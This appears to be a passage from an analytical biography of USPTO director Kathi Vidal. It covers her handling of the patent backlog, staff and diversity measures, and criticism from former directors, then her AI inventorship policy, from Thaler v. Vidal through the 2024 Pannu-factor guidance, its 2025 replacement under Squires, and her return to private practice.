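The backlog had grown by nearly 30 percent in five years, according to Senator Dick Durbin. That implies a backlog of around 620,000 in 2020, two years before Vidal arrived, and the agency had no confirmed director for 15 of the following months. Vidal therefore inherited some of the growth, and a director cannot control how many applications come in. But she ran the office for more than half of the five years, and the backlog was still too large at the end of them. The office lost more than 350 examiners between January and March 2025, after she had left, but Durbin said explicitly that it had already been falling behind.

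Leahy had told Vidal that an examiner gets 19 hours for each application. At that rate, the 800,000 applications in the queue would take about 15 million hours. Durbin's figures imply a staff of roughly 8,500 examiners, so clearing the queue would take the whole staff close to a full working year, even if no new applications came in. One more hour per application would add about 5 percent to the work. Vidal told the committee that she favoured more time where the technology or the law was difficult. That may well produce better patents, but it lengthens the wait unless the office hires enough examiners to make up for it.

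Vidal did more for the examiners. She heard from about 2,000 of the agency's 14,000 employees in listening sessions. Phillips credits the sessions with the examiners' first pay increase in 10 years and their union's first new collective bargaining agreement in more than 38 years. Better pay should help the office keep experienced people, who work faster than trainees. But any such benefit would have come mostly after she left, and the losses of early 2025 would have hidden it.

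### Wider participation

When Vidal was nominated, only 22 percent of US patents listed a woman among the inventors, by the USPTO's count. Cost is one obstacle, since legal fees are often far higher than the office's charges. In 2011, Congress told the agency to support free legal help for inventors with little money, and within five years programmes covered every state. Vidal wanted to add free help with cases at the PTAB, but plans for that were already under way at the time of her hearing, so she deserves credit more for backing the work than for starting it.

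The patent bar was another obstacle. To represent applicants, a person had to pass the USPTO's exam and have a scientific or technical background, which excluded most designers. In January 2024 the agency opened a separate bar for design patents, which protect how a product looks, to people with degrees in subjects such as industrial design, architecture and fine art. They still can't handle patents on how something works, so the change affects only a small part of the profession.

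Vidal told Phillips that every person put forward to her for promotion within the agency in the first month and a half was a white man. She decided that the process was broken and required hiring managers to make three "attestations", formal statements meant to show that the competition had been open. Managers who could not make them had to search again. The requirement was meant to stop managers from looking for someone just like the last person in the job. Vidal said that this raised the diversity of the agency's leadership by 5 percent in her last year. She did not say whether she meant 5 percentage points or 5 percent of the previous share, which could be a handful of people.

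### Criticism from two former directors

Iancu and David Kappos, who ran the USPTO under President Obama, publicly criticised Vidal while she was in office. They lead the Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for strong patent rights. In February 2023 a bipartisan coalition attacked her request for public comments on possible changes to patent practice, arguing that the system did not need fixing and that interference would affect every industry, according to a headline listed under World IP Review's *Vidal confirmed as the USPTO director*.

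Patent owners have a serious case against her. An investor who puts money into a drug or a chip years before it sells relies on the patent to hold. If the office that granted the patent keeps inviting arguments that patents are a problem, and makes it easier for a defendant to attack one in two places, the patent is worth less to that investor even if nobody challenges it. Small companies suffer most, because they have the least money to defend a patent twice. Vidal loosened *Fintiv* by memo within weeks of taking office, after answering "Yes" to Tillis.

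In the January 2025 interview with Phillips, Vidal replied that such criticism was hard on USPTO staff and that people outside "don't see all the levers that are being pulled within the government". She said she had needed to work with the White House, the State Department and the health department, and that there were things she could not disclose. This is a weak answer, particularly to Kappos and Iancu, who had both done the job and knew about the levers. It also does not address the argument about investors.

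Her other defence, that her policies were balanced and favoured no industry, is stronger. Patent owners disliked the 2022 memo, and companies that rely on IPR disliked the 2023 proposals. She also kept the *Fintiv* rule, which Cornyn and Leahy had wanted to abolish.

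## AI policy in office, departure and return to private practice

When Vidal became director in April 2022, the USPTO was already in court over whether a computer program could be an inventor. Even a useful invention cannot be patented if nobody qualifies as its inventor.

### Thaler v. Vidal

Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, applied in July 2019 for patents on a "Fractal Container" for food and a "Neural Flame", a flashing signal light. He named a program, DABUS, as the only inventor of both. Where the form asked for the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He also submitted the inventor's statement on the program's behalf and a document transferring all the program's rights to himself. The USPTO refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in April 2020, and a federal judge in Virginia upheld the refusal in September 2021. The case bears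 Vidal's name only because she was director when Thaler's appeal was heard.

On August 5, 2022, the Federal Circuit ruled for the USPTO in *Thaler v. Vidal*. Judge Leonard Stark, who wrote the opinion, based the decision on the word "individual" in the Patent Act and declined to consider the nature of invention or the rights of machines. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, and the Supreme Court had held in 2012 that "individual" in a statute means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark found no such indication in the Act, which refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires the inventor to swear to a belief about who made the invention.

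Thaler pointed out that another section of the Act lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent. Stark answered that the same section makes this subject to the Act's other requirements, including its definition of an inventor. Thaler also argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage people to innovate and publish the results. Stark called this argument speculative and unsupported by the statute. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023. The legal reasoning is hard to fault, but it does not settle whether the rule is good. In the law review article *Robot Inventors*, Perritt called the usual justifications for the rule thin and unpersuasive.

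Stark wrote in the ruling that the court was not deciding whether people could patent inventions they had made with AI's help, which was the most common situation. The question had not come up because Thaler insisted that he contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, and the USPTO did not dispute it. Examiners still needed an answer, and Vidal was responsible for providing it.

### The February 2024 guidance

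Vidal's staff asked the public 11 questions about AI and inventorship in February 2023, then heard 32 speakers at two sessions and received 69 written comments. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the director to publish guidance within 120 days. Vidal signed the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), which took effect on February 13, 2024, about two weeks before the deadline. It covered pending applications and patents already granted. Like the USPTO's other guidance, it did not bind the courts.

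The guidance started from *Thaler*, which held that only a human can be an inventor. It applied the same rule to joint inventors, so a company cannot list an engineer and a chatbot together. But under the Patent Act, an invention can still be patented if someone used an advanced tool to make it. Though Vidal accepted that an AI system might do things that would count as inventing if a person did them, examiners were to disregard this and ask only whether a human had contributed enough.

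To decide what was enough, Vidal borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 Federal Circuit case about who counts as a joint inventor. Each person must:

- contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or, in some cases, to making it work for the first time
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention
- do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors

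A person who fails any of these "Pannu factors" is not an inventor. The first factor includes an alternative for fields such as chemistry, where a researcher may not have a definite idea of a compound until an experiment succeeds. In other fields, building what someone else has thought of does not make someone an inventor. Courts had used the factors to decide how to credit people who worked together, and Vidal extended them to one person working alone with an AI system.

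Examiners had to apply the test to each claim separately. Suppose an engineer contributed significantly to nine claims in an application, but the tenth covers a feature that came entirely from an AI system. The engineer can keep the nine but must cancel or amend the tenth. Naming another inventor would not make the tenth claim acceptable unless that person contributed significantly to it.

Several principles set out how the factors might apply. Giving an AI system a problem to solve is not inventing, although writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Recognising that the system's answer is useful does not necessarily make someone an inventor, but improving the answer can. Someone who designs or trains a model to solve a specific problem may be an inventor of what it produces, but someone who merely owns or oversees the model is not.

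The guidance depended heavily on applicants' honesty. The USPTO continued to presume that the people named on an application were the true inventors. Applicants did not have to say whether they had used AI, but they did have to disclose evidence that a named person's supposed contribution had come from an AI system. An examiner with a reasonable basis for doubt could ask for more information. But because examiners see the finished application without the chat history behind it, a false claim of inventorship would be more likely to come out years later in a lawsuit, when the other side can demand the records.

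### Two versions of a toy-car part

The USPTO illustrated the test with a transaxle, a unit that combines a car's gearbox and drive axle, for a remote-control car. *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (Kim, Kumar and Sked, 2024), slides for a public webinar, went through the reasoning claim by claim. Ruth and Morgan, engineers at an imaginary toy company, ask an AI system for an original transaxle design for a model car, with a drawing and a description. The system produces a casing that splits into two halves along a vertical plane, with axle shafts extending from it and a removable transmission fastened inside. The engineers agree that the design should work, and the company tries to patent it.

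They are not the inventors, because recognising a problem, here the need for a transaxle, is not conception. Their prompt only restated the problem, and approving the answer added nothing to it. Morgan then builds the part from steel, exactly as drawn. This doesn't make Morgan an inventor, because steel is a common material for such parts and choosing it is trivial next to the whole design.

In the version that passes, the engineers ask the AI system for alternatives and get a casing that splits horizontally. They experiment with it and arrive at a different design, with an elongated casing, the transmission and shafts in the lower two-thirds, and the split in the upper third. Morgan also designs a new clip to hold the transmission in place. Ruth and Morgan are now joint inventors, even though the horizontal split came from the AI system, because the arrangement and the clip are their own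 work and central to the claim.

The company gets a narrower patent as a result. The claim that fails lists only a few general features and would have covered many competing transaxles. The claim that passes also requires the particular proportions and the clip, so a rival could avoid it by using a different fastener. Under Vidal's guidance, then, a company could often protect its engineers' version of an AI system's idea but not the idea itself.

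Maverick, who oversaw the AI system's training, is not an inventor here either, because Maverick knew nothing about transaxles and was not trying to solve this problem. The USPTO's other example, about a drug for prostate cancer, is less clear-cut. A professor uses a university's existing model to predict which compounds will bind to a protein. The top candidate has unwanted effects, so she and a postdoctoral researcher alter its structure. They are inventors, but the data scientist who trained the model and the specialist who ran it are not. If the specialist instead helps the professor build a new model to optimise drug compounds, both are inventors of the resulting compound.

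IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024), a post on an intellectual property blog, identified this as the most likely source of trouble. A model built for one specific problem can be hard to distinguish from one built for a more general problem, and ownership of a valuable drug could depend on the distinction. The post treated inventions with no human contributor as a smaller concern, arguing that almost any valuable AI-assisted invention would have enough human input to qualify. That judgment was about the models of mid-2024 and becomes less reliable as AI systems need less direction.

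### Vidal's reasons and the rest of the AI guidance

In *AI and inventorship guidance* (2024), a USPTO blog post published on the day of the announcement, Vidal said she wanted patents to reward human ingenuity and the investment needed to turn ideas into products, including when people use AI. But she also wanted to avoid granting patents so freely that they would lock up ideas later inventors need. She decided against a new disclosure requirement because AI was becoming so common that its part in an invention would be increasingly hard to identify.

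Vidal also told examiners not to consider whether developers had trained an AI system on other people's intellectual property. She reasoned that a patent does not let its owner use someone else's invention, so an inventor who builds on a patented machine still needs permission from the owner of the machine's patent, whether or not the inventor used AI.

The office relied mainly on existing rules to govern lawyers' use of AI in preparing filings. Anyone who submits a document to the USPTO certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its factual claims have support, or are likely to have it after further investigation. A lawyer who files an AI system's invented citation is therefore responsible for it. The office first issued guidance on this for its patent and trademark boards, then extended it to other filings in April 2024.

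In July 2024 the patent office updated its guidance on which AI inventions are eligible for patents. Vidal could not change the two-step eligibility test, which she had argued from both sides in SAP and Chamberlain, because it came from the courts. The office instead added examples of how to apply it. In one example, a claim to training a neural network and using it to find anomalies in data is ineligible. A claim that uses the network to detect malicious internet traffic and then block it is eligible, because it improves the security of a computer network. This closely follows the distinction in SAP between improving a machine, which can make an invention eligible, and improving only a calculation, which is not enough.

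### The November 2025 replacement

Vidal's inventorship guidance lasted about 21 months. Her successor, John Squires, replaced it with the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), announced on November 26 and published in the Federal Register two days later. According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025), the office said it was carrying out President Trump's January 2025 order to review the previous administration's AI policies. The new notice is two pages long, compared with nine for Vidal's, and unlike hers it contains no request for public comments.

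| | February 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system as a named inventor | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Test for one person using AI | Pannu factors | Ordinary conception test |
| Test for several people using AI | Pannu factors | Pannu factors |
| Presumption that the named inventors are correct | Yes | Yes |
| Priority from a foreign application naming only an AI system | Not accepted | Not accepted |
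| Specific principles on prompts and on building or owning a model | Yes | No |

Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Scraps Biden-Era AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance* (2025) reported Squires's objection that Vidal had used a test for joint inventors where there were none. An AI system is not a person, so someone working alone with one has no co-inventor. This is a good point, because the Pannu factors' requirement to do more than explain known ideas to "the real inventors" makes little sense when the only other participant is a program. In her notice, Vidal acknowledged that courts generally applied the factors to two or more people, then stated that "it follows" that they apply to one person using AI, without citing a case that had done so.

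Her approach did solve a practical problem, though. Under the ordinary test, a lone inventor must have a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. Read strictly, that would exclude an engineer whose AI system supplied even one essential feature. Vidal avoided this by using the Pannu factors, which require only a significant contribution. Squires solved the same problem by treating AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and relying on older cases in which inventors could use other people's ideas and help without losing their patents.

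It is unclear how Squires's version would treat the first transaxle. The engineers could argue that they met the new notice's description of conception because, after reading the AI system's design, they knew its every feature and could describe it well enough for a skilled person to build. An examiner could reply that the idea did not form in their minds and that they began with only a general goal, which the notice says is not enough. Vidal's guidance had ruled out the engineers' argument almost completely. The replacement does not address that argument, and its comparison of AI to laboratory equipment makes the argument easier to accept.

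Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the Patent Docs blog, argued that the law was the same and that examiners were only being encouraged to read the same cases more flexibly and in favour of granting patents. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, called the notice a significant policy shift and still treated it as current in March 2026. Rich and Borella have the better argument about the law, because neither notice binds a court. An applicant may find it easier to get a patent under Squires, but a competitor can still argue in a lawsuit that no human conceived the invention. Dated records of what the engineers asked for, changed and tested would be useful evidence under either version.

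Squires also took a broader view of which AI inventions are eligible for patents. The law firm Crowell's *Director Squires Revamps the Workings of the US Patent Office* recounts that he threw out a PTAB ruling that a machine-learning application was ineligible, writing that excluding AI inventions as a category would endanger American leadership in the field. He wanted examiners to rely instead on the other requirements for a patent, such as novelty. The decision came in September 2025, between reminders about eligibility in August and further memos in December, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions*. In April 2025, however, the Federal Circuit had held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible. Some patents that Squires's examiners grant may therefore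 fail in court.

### Resignation and successors

Vidal announced in November 2024, after Trump won the presidential election, that she would leave the office. In her farewell letter to staff, which Noonan (2024) published on Patent Docs, she credited the office's success to "putting employees first" and said she would hand over to her deputy, Derrick Brent, in the second week of December. Her old firm, Winston & Strawn, announced her return on November 18 in *Director of United States Patent and Trademark Office Kathi Vidal to Rejoin* (2024).

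Vidal almost certainly left office on December 13, though some accounts give December 16, the day she started at Winston & Strawn. Kass (2024), in *Vidal Reflects On USPTO Achievements As She Leaves Office*, reported on Thursday, December 12, that her last day would be Friday and that she would rejoin the firm on Monday. The USPTO's archived biography *Derrick Brent* lists Brent as her deputy until December 13 and then as acting director.

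Like Vidal, Brent had worked as an engineer, in his case at General Motors, before becoming a lawyer. He was later chief counsel to Senator Barbara Boxer. Crouch (2024), in *USPTO Director Vidal Announces December Departure*, understood from Vidal's announcement that Brent would stay until the Senate confirmed a replacement, but noted the president could change this at any time. Trump replaced Brent on his first day in office. Coke Morgan Stewart became acting director on January 20, 2025, and could stay for 300 days under federal law, according to WilmerHale's *USPTO and the new Trump Administration* (2025). Under Stewart, the office withdrew Vidal's 2022 memo on discretionary denials.

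Squires, a former chief intellectual property counsel at Goldman Sachs, became the next confirmed director. The Senate approved him on September 18, 2025, in a single 51–47 vote on 48 nominees, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. He was sworn in on September 23. The next day he signed his first two patents, one on distributed-ledger technology, which underlies cryptocurrencies, and one on medical diagnostics. IPWatchdog's *Squires Signs First Patents, Signals Commitment to Keep Emerging Technologies Eligible* (2025) noted that both fields often run into patent-eligibility problems. Stewart stayed on as deputy director, according to WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2025).

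### Back at Winston & Strawn

Vidal rejoined the litigation department as a partner in Washington and in her old Silicon Valley office, and returned to the firm's Executive Committee. The firm became Winston Taylor in 2026 after combining with Taylor Wessing, a London-based law firm.

Her work is broader than it was before 2022, when almost all of it was litigation. Winston & Strawn's 2025 biography of her lists patent trials and advice on AI, including issues that involve both intellectual property and privacy. Intellectual property and privacy interests can conflict when, for example, a company owns a valuable AI model but trained it on customers' records that it may use only for limited purposes.

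The move also raises the reverse of the question Senator Kennedy asked at her confirmation. A federal conflict-of-interest law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government in a specific case they handled personally, which for Vidal would include OpenSky. The law does not stop her from advising companies on policies she wrote or those that replaced them.
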